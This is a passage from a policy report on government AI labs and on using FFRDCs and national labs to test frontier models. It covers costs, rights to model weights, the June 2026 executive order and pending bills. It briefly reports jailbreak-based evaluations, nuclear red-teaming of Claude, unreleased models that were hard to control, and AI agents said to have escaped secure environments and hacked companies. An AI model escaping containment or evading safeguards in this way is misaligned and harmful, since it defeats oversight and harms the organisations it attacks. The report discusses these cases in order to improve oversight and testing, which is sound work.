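The companies would also want protection from antitrust law before they pooled their research. Wilson's informal assurances did not stop the case against AT&T, so AI companies would probably ask Congress for a written exemption. The exemption should cover only work inside the lab, because otherwise the companies could use their meetings there to coordinate prices and product releases.

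An AI company, a data-centre builder and a university would make a more conventional team. It would be easier to manage than three rivals, but the AI company would have the same conflict of interest as if it ran the lab alone.

### Turning a company into a lab

Schneier and Sanders would convert OpenAI and Anthropic into public labs only if the financial markets had already rejected the companies. They argue that public labs could use less computing power by training fewer competing models. They also point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs. Those labs are far smaller than the American companies.

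Their plan would put staff on civil-service pay, so a converted company would look more like the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government runs itself, than like a GOCO lab. To use the contractor-operated form, the government would have to take the assets and then hire a separate organisation to run them, perhaps a nonprofit that the company's former managers set up.

Anthropic is far from the failure the plan requires. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its October filing, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. At its $1.5 trillion valuation when it went public in November, buying the company would cost as much as 47 years of research at all FFRDCs combined.

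The government might be able to take control for much less. The Constitution lets it seize private property, including shares, if it pays just compensation. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) points to two special classes of Anthropic stock. One lets a trust choose most of the directors, and the other gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Neither carries any right to profits. A court would probably find them worth something, but perhaps far less than the whole company.

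Porcaro presents this as a hypothesis, and concedes that shareholders would sue and that a court might be sceptical of such a novel approach. A president who acted without Congress would face a further challenge. Even if the approach worked, the government would control a company whose profits still belonged to other people.

Senator Sanders's bill to take half of each large AI company would have nearly the opposite effect. According to *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026), the bill is meant to pay the proceeds to Americans every year. At Anthropic, half of the ordinary shares would bring in half the profits but leave the founders with a majority of the votes, unless the law overrode the company's rules.

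### Knowledge that staff take with them

Control of a company is much less useful if its researchers leave. jhallard describes training as a craft without a reliable method. Experiments succeed or fail for reasons nobody fully understands, and a handful of people can make the difference between a leading model and an average one. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers there can join a rival at once.

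jhallard expects that if the government forced a company to work against its staff's wishes, work would slow and a few people would resign, probably starting with safety researchers. This would force managers to reorganise teams and make investors see political risk, and the company would struggle to pay for its computing. The government would rescue it in return for more control, which would slow it down further. The government would end up controlling a company that had fallen behind the frontier.

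The story is a thought experiment about a single company under pressure, and each step could turn out differently. Researchers could only move to a better employer if one existed. In the collapse that Schneier and Sanders imagine, private labs might have little money to hire them, so the threat of departures would be weakest when Schneier and Sanders want the government to act. The threat would be strongest if the government seized a thriving company, which is Porcaro's scenario.

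Some of this knowledge may also come to depend less on individual employees. As AI models write more code and run more experiments, more of what a company knows should end up in software and records that a government could take over, though someone would still have to decide which experiments are worth running.

A voluntary subsidiary would largely avoid this problem, because nobody would have to join it. But its recruits would probably be those comfortable with secret government work, and they might not include the people the lab needed most.

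### What a lab at the frontier would cost

FFRDCs together spent $31.8 billion on research in fiscal year 2025, hardly more than the year before, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. Sandia, the largest, spent $4.7 billion in 2025. Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Fortune reported in October, though that includes things such as warehouses.

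Anthropic is a better guide because it does little besides AI. In early November it disclosed $895.4 billion of future purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). A week later it raised the total to $900.9 billion, which equals about 28 years of research spending at all FFRDCs combined.

That total is a poor measure of what a lab would cost each year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of it falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) adds that $213.8 billion of the earlier total came with conditions or a right to cancel. But the total leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments.

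Anthropic rents computing from Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI for nearly $1.25 billion a month, according to Techopedia. This is a rough yardstick for the cost of a single large site.

| What the government would own or rent | Rough cost per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of a model's weights, and enough chips for a few thousand users | Tens or hundreds of millions of dollars | A rough guess, without the price of the model |
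| One large secure site | $15 billion | Anthropic's rent for SpaceX and xAI computing |
| All the computing of a frontier company | $40 billion to $71 billion | Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 spending times four, and its payments due over 12 months |

Matching a whole company would therefore cost more than all existing FFRDCs combined. A government lab without paying customers could spend less, but if Anthropic became such a lab, Congress would need to replace its customer revenue, which was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This would be a particular problem after a seizure because the company's suppliers would still expect payment.

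One secure site would be more realistic, although it would cost more than three times as much as Sandia. It could train a large model with methods developed elsewhere, but it would struggle to stay at the frontier alone because companies with several such sites could try many more ideas. Its funding would also be less certain than a company's. The Genesis agreements limit DOE's payments to money that Congress has provided, while Anthropic has made commitments that run to 2045. Chip makers and power companies might charge more to a customer with yearly budgets, or serve it last.

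Almost any agency could afford to own only the weights. The government could run the model without the company's permission and keep it available if the company failed. But it would have no control over training, and within months it would need a copy of a newer model. A sponsor that only wants a dependable model for secret work should start by owning the weights, and pay for a site only if it also needs to control how the model is made.

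### Who would own the weights and the data?

Under DOE's standard data clause for lab operators, the government owns technical data and software that the operator first produces under the contract. That should cover a model trained from scratch at a GOCO lab. Sandia's 1949 contract also let the government demand any record the lab made and let the Atomic Energy Commission decide who could patent the lab's inventions.

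The Genesis agreements give the government fewer rights. Their definition of an "AI Artifact" includes a model's weights, but the company and its partners divide the rights in a separate agreement. The agreements offer a choice of patent terms, including the standard federal clause, which lets a company own what it invents and gives the government a free licence.

Suppose a company brings a model it trained at its own expense to Fermilab, a DOE physics lab near Chicago, and adapts it with the lab's data. Fermilab's *Contractor's Obligations Regarding Funding Opportunity Announcement DE-FOA-0003612 Genesis Mission* (2026) sets out what would happen next:

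- The company could keep its original trade secrets confidential with no time limit, although the government and its labs could use any that it handed over.
- It could keep the cleaned-up data and the data from building the new model away from the public for up to five years, or longer with DOE's permission. After that, the government could do what it liked with them.
- If the project was open research, the government would have unlimited rights to everything the company delivered from the start.

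Five years is a reasonable time to protect a scientific data set, but it is several times the useful life of a frontier model. The government's rights also apply only to what the company delivers. A company could let scientists use a model through DOE's planned science cloud and argue that it never delivered the weights. A sponsor that wants the weights should list them explicitly as a deliverable.

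The Fermilab clause also defines "AI Artifact" twice. The first definition covers anything that participants create, use or improve in the project, which could include the company's original model, while the second covers only what they develop. The company and the lab would have to agree which definition applies before starting work.

Other terms restrict where the results can go. For two years after a project ends, the company needs DOE's approval to share unpublished results with foreign-controlled organisations, although it may release them publicly under an open-source licence. If a participant's financial troubles create too great a risk that a hostile country will get the results, all rights and access end immediately. An operating contract would also need to guarantee that the government kept its own copy of the model and the right to run it, because an operator's failure is one of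 the most likely reasons a sponsor would need both.

### Models that companies may not want to release

A company may have the most reason to volunteer to run a government-owned lab if it has a model it considers too dangerous to sell. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies reportedly had models that proved hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

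Two dozen people can't speak for companies with thousands of employees, and the most fearful employees may be the most willing to talk to a reporter. Still, a model that nobody plans to sell would suit a government lab unusually well. The operator would have no commercial version to favour, and the lab would need computing power for a few researchers instead of millions of customers. Employees who thought the company was moving too fast might welcome a place where they could study the model without pressure to release it.

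The company might still want to keep the model for itself. According to Mills, staff were debating whether to use future models only inside the companies. A model that never reaches customers can still write code and help design its successor, which would make it one of the company's most valuable assets. If the company gave the government a copy and kept its own, it would do little to reduce the danger.

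Moving to a government site also wouldn't make the model easier to control, and employees who fear releasing it may be just as afraid of what the government would do with it. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, they could reasonably ask whether officials would order them to remove its safeguards. A sponsor hoping to recruit them should write limits on its own use of the model into the contract before asking for the weights.

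## Using FFRDCs and national laboratories to evaluate AI models

If the government only wants to know how dangerous a company's model is, it needs an evaluator that can test the model and someone with the power to act on the result. It doesn't need to own the model or run a lab that builds one. An FFRDC is better suited to testing models than to building them, but a sponsor would first have to show that the Commerce Department's own testing centre couldn't do the job as well.

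That centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) gives its current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

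### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator can learn a lot by questioning a model over the internet, as customers do. Other tests, such as finding out what the model can do once someone has trained away its refusals, require the evaluator to have the weights and run the model on its own chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal to expand the Commerce centre, cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough. By comparison, Meta used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models. But the evaluator's cluster would hold several companies' most valuable secrets, so it would have to withstand attacks by a foreign intelligence service. The proposal concludes that the centre would need such a cluster to hold weights without an unacceptable risk of theft.

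Classified knowledge matters in only a few fields, but it is indispensable there. A tester who doesn't know how a nuclear weapon works can't tell whether a model's advice on building one is correct.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) offers a useful standard for independence. This open letter, which has more than 100 signatories, is about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. It says an evaluator should not belong to a frontier AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings, and should have full control over what it writes. A government evaluator also needs some protection from government officials, who may want a particular answer.

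Speed matters because a warning is most useful before the company releases the model. The warning must also be enforceable in case the company disagrees. None of the four main candidates has the legal power to delay a release, so they differ only in how well they meet the other needs.

| Candidate | Access to models | Classified knowledge | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Agreements with some developers | Depends on other agencies | Has nothing to sell, but answers to political appointees | Already testing, but slow to hire |
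| DOE weapons labs | Partnerships with several developers | Best on nuclear weapons | Use the companies' models and want their help | Cleared staff and secure buildings available now |
| Existing FFRDCs | Would need new agreements | Strong on defence and cyber | Don't rely on developers' money, but depend on their sponsors | Contracts in place, but Congress caps defence centres' staff time |
| A new FFRDC | Would need new agreements | None at first | Depends on its operator and mission | 12 to 18 months to set up, then clearances |

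### What they have tested so far

The Commerce centre's best-known early evaluation, from September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The work was useful, but it was an easy case for a government evaluator because anyone could download DeepSeek's models without permission and the result suited a department that promotes American technology. Testing an American company's unreleased model is harder because the centre needs the company's permission and a poor result could be awkward for the department.

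The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. However, the agreements did not cover other frontier companies or provide for publishing the evaluation results.

DualChem came out in October 2026. The centre developed this chemistry test with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI. Experts wrote 600 questions about procedures that could make either a useful substance or a harmful one. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, while the best answered about 67% correctly. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts', and the models usually answered even when they identified the danger. Scale's researchers had expected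 more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

These results are better evidence of the models' judgement than of the danger they pose. A score of 67% indicates a good deal of chemistry knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a beginner could use the model's answers to make a weapon. Finding that out would take an experiment with people. The test's main strength is that Scale has kept the questions private, so companies can't train their models to pass it.

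DualChem also illustrates two of the centre's weaknesses. The partnership began in February 2025 and took 20 months to produce its first benchmark, during which the leading companies replaced their models at least twice. Meta, which trains large models, also bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so Scale would have trouble meeting the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, at least when judging Meta and its rivals. The centre could reduce that problem by choosing the final questions and running the official tests itself.

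NNSA, which sponsors the weapons labs, has run an evaluation that neither Scale nor the Commerce centre could run alone. From April 2024 its experts tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude in a top-secret setting. The findings are classified, but NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could use outside that setting. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a test on several hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of those about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. In real use, though, it flagged some harmless conversations about nuclear issues in the news.

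This is the clearest case of secret knowledge improving a commercial model's safety. The public numbers measure how well a filter recognises questions, but they don't measure how much Claude could have told a weapon builder, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

MITRE has worked mainly on cyberattacks and on the reliability of AI that agencies plan to use. It opened an AI assurance lab in 2024, and in 2025 its researchers published OCCULT, a method for judging how much a language model could help an attacker. One part is a multiple-choice exam on attackers' techniques, and DeepSeek's R1 model answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. The method also calls for trials on simulated networks, because answering questions about a technique is different from carrying it out. In 2024, joint advice from the Software Engineering Institute and OpenAI had similarly favoured realistic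 tasks over exam questions.

### The order of June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, didn't give any of these four the leading role in testing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop classified benchmarks of models' cyber abilities within 60 days, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It gave NIST only a consulting role and doesn't mention the Department of Energy or any FFRDC.

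The order describes a voluntary process. A developer can ask whether a model it is developing is covered, and the director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licences or approvals.

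Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer a week and still take part. The Congressional Research Service points to other possible gaps, including developers that decline to join and an overly narrow definition of covered models. The order also provides no new money. Its benchmarks measure only cyber abilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon would not by itself make a model covered.

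It also ties the government's access to a planned release, although a model can do harm before then. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. A 30-day look at finished models would come too late for incidents like these. An evaluator would need access to models while the company was still training them and using them internally.

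The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). It outlined the framework to a handful of technology companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says this preview largely left out open-source developers. Advocacy groups wrote to ask for the rest of the framework, according to IAPP (2026), a privacy professionals' association. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get it.

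Keeping test questions secret makes sense, because companies could otherwise train their models on them. Keeping the rules secret is much harder to defend, because a developer that hasn't seen them can't know which results would delay a release, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treats competing developers alike.

The process may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. The administration had Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, which shows that officials can block a model without a licensing law. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", though the group wants Congress to act and so has reason to stress the problem. An evaluator's findings could then determine whether a model is released or stays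 available, under rules that neither the evaluator nor the company has seen.

### Who would check the NSA?

The NSA helps write the cyber benchmarks, and its director alone decides which models meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and standing to catch mistakes. The NSA has another conflict of interest, which the plan doesn't discuss at length. It reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, so it may value the abilities it is supposed to flag as dangerous.

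The federation's plan, published on 9 October, would have the Defense Department appoint existing FFRDCs as outside assessors. It names four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. All have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

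The federation's version is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme through which agencies approve cloud services after an outside assessor has examined them. Under FedRAMP, the cloud company usually hires its own assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to keep the company happy. The federation's version avoids this because the government would pay the assessor.

The plan needs no new FFRDC, so the yearly ban on creating them for defence doesn't apply. It would still compete with other work for the limited staff time Congress allows defence centres. So far it is only a recommendation, but the administration could adopt it without waiting for Congress.

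Its weak point is that the four centres chosen as assessors depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. The NSA itself sponsors one of them, the Center for Communications and Computing. The federation argues that the centres have no stake in the result because they don't depend on developers' money. But the budget fight that followed RAND's failure to support the B-70 bomber suggests that a sponsor might threaten the funding of an assessor that contradicted it.

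A better arrangement would use at least one assessor funded outside the Pentagon's budget, such as a DOE lab, and give the assessors a protected right to report disagreements to Congress. The NSA could still overrule them, but it could not keep the disagreement secret.

### When the evaluator is also a partner

The DOE labs are independent of the NSA but less independent of AI companies. The weapons labs use OpenAI's models, and the Genesis Mission relies on AI companies as partners and donors.

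The labs do well on ownership under the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, since no AI company owns or governs them. They do worse on other business ties. OpenAI supplies tools that their scientists use, and a donor could stop giving because of a test result even if its gifts were never formally conditional on one. Nobody has shown that a lab softened its findings to please a partner, but most of the nuclear findings are secret, so outsiders would be unlikely to know if one had.

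A lab is unlikely to falsify results. It would more probably put off an awkward test, accept a company's explanation too readily, or describe a serious flaw as something the two were working on together. NNSA's work on the nuclear classifier raises a similar problem. NNSA helped design the classifier, so it would partly be judging its own work if it later had to decide whether the classifier was good enough.

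DOE's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split the commission in 1974 because many people thought its promotion of nuclear power had weakened its regulation. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety regulation, while the labs ended up in DOE. Making DOE the main evaluator of AI models while it recruits their developers for the Genesis Mission would again combine promotion and regulation in one agency.

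Labs learn about models partly by using them, so cutting all ties would be a mistake. A lab could instead put its testers in a separate unit with its own budget, bar them from partnership projects, and pay for all the computing they use. It could also write down before each test which results would count as dangerous, and have a second lab repeat a sample of the tests. The second lab's partnerships would matter too. Having Livermore repeat a Los Alamos test of an OpenAI model would add little independence, because Livermore also uses OpenAI's models.

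The Commerce centre has no such partnerships, but politics could influence it more directly. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), The Information reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited to help manage the centre six months earlier. The move might give the testers more influence over decisions, but it would also put them closer to officials who want American AI to succeed and take experienced people out of a small organisation.

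### Proposals to make testing compulsory

The most direct proposal for DOE is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A company that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. DOE would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including options for managing superintelligence, which could include nationalisation. Congress has not passed the bill.

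It would give an evaluator with classified knowledge the access and enforcement that the June order lacks. But it would also give DOE the double role that Congress took away from the Atomic Energy Commission. An easy fix would be to have DOE's labs run the tests and another agency decide how to respond to the results.

The FRONTIER Act would rely on private testers. According to a July summary by Representative Lori Trahan's office (2026), the government would license independent verification organisations, and each very large developer would have to retain one to assess how it handles catastrophic risks. Developers would also have to report such risks from models they use only internally. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

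An FFRDC would fit badly into a system in which developers choose and pay their verifiers, because verifiers would compete for clients and FFRDCs are not allowed to compete with private firms. An FFRDC could still write the tests that licensed verifiers have to use, or check a sample of their work.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test models before deployment. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body could pay market salaries, and its members could agree to give it access. If the companies governed it, it would fail the forum's test of independence. It would also still need government labs for nuclear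 questions.

Senators were also working on several AI proposals in the autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework that includes a federal testing role (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, Roll Call, 2026). Neither proposal has become law.

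*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned and undated policy paper, gives the national labs a more limited role. They would work with NIST and defence, intelligence and health agencies to set hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and buildings, to check that the safeguards matched the hazard. The paper sets out principles but does not include bill text.

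Setting levels is a good use of the labs because it draws on their knowledge without making them judge their partners. But it would be harder than the paper suggests. DOE sorts its nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, which inspectors can measure. AI has no equally good measure. Training compute is easy to count, but a better training method can produce a more dangerous model with less of it. The level would have to depend on tests of what a model can do, and DualChem alone took 20 months.

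The examiners would need protection from becoming too close to the companies. The 2003 commission doubted the objectivity of federal officials at DOE's labs who had worked beside an operator's staff for years. Moving examiners between companies every year or two would help, but they would know each company's systems less well.

### Founding a new FFRDC

The most detailed plan for a new centre, still only a proposal, is the National AI Laboratory that the Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor. It would develop ways to measure models, test them for security risks, and advise the department on standards and export controls. It would also promote American AI products abroad. Another organization should do the promotion, because a lab with a duty to help sell American models would find it awkward to publish their flaws.

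To carry out the plan, the department would first have to pass the usual tests of need and in-house expertise. It would then publish at least three notices over 90 days, invite comments, and have the White House's procurement office review the plan. After that, it could choose an operator and sign a sponsoring agreement. It would also have to persuade Congress to keep funding the lab.

The federation argues that the Software Engineering Institute serves the Pentagon, that Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mostly apply AI to science, and that work at companies and universities doesn't cover everything Commerce needs. This is a reasonable case for a new lab to develop a broad science of testing. The case is weaker for cyber tests, because the federation's own October plan praises four existing centres for their experience in that field.

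The requirement for expertise is also hard to meet. The federation says the Commerce centre would supply it, but the federation wants an FFRDC mainly because federal pay and hiring rules keep that centre from recruiting enough specialists. If three senior officials leave for the White House, the department will have even fewer people who can judge the quality of the work. A sponsor should therefore strengthen its own staff before it hires an operator.

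Universities and nonprofits, including some that specialise in measuring AI, could run the lab. MITRE would be an obvious bidder because it already operates the department's only FFRDC, the National Cybersecurity FFRDC. A nonprofit that earns much of its income from testing models for AI companies would know more about frontier models, but it would have to give up that business.

The federation's proposed prototype lab, with dozens of researchers and support staff, would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full lab, the federation cites the Software Engineering Institute's annual budget of about $130 million as a guide. Neither figure clearly includes a secure facility for model weights. The federation's proposal for expanding the Commerce centre does include one, with an estimated set-up cost of $155 million to $275 million and running costs of $67 million to $155 million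 a year. The centre's total budget in mid-2025 was $10 million.

A well-equipped FFRDC and a well-equipped government centre would cost roughly the same. The FFRDC would have an advantage in hiring, but the government centre already exists, and Congress could give it special authority to hire faster and pay more.

Recent FFRDCs have taken 12 to 18 months from the first notice to operation. The Department of Homeland Security announced its systems engineering centre in April 2008 and in 2009 chose MITRE to run it. The Department of Commerce gave notice of the National Cybersecurity FFRDC on 22 April 2013 and awarded the contract on 24 September 2014, 17 months later. On that schedule, a centre announced in January 2027 would open between January and July 2028, and newly hired staff would then wait months for clearances.

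The choice of sponsor could add to the delay. A Pentagon centre would have to wait for Congress to lift the yearly ban, which doesn't affect Commerce or DOE. But DOE already has 16 FFRDCs, which would make it harder to argue that it needs another.

Commerce could start sooner by using its existing centre, the National Cybersecurity FFRDC. Testing models for their ability to attack computers would probably fit the centre's present purpose, so the department could order that work under an existing arrangement while it prepared the case for a new lab. Testing for chemical and biological dangers probably wouldn't fit, and with such a large change to its basic purpose, the centre would have to pass the same test of need as a new FFRDC.
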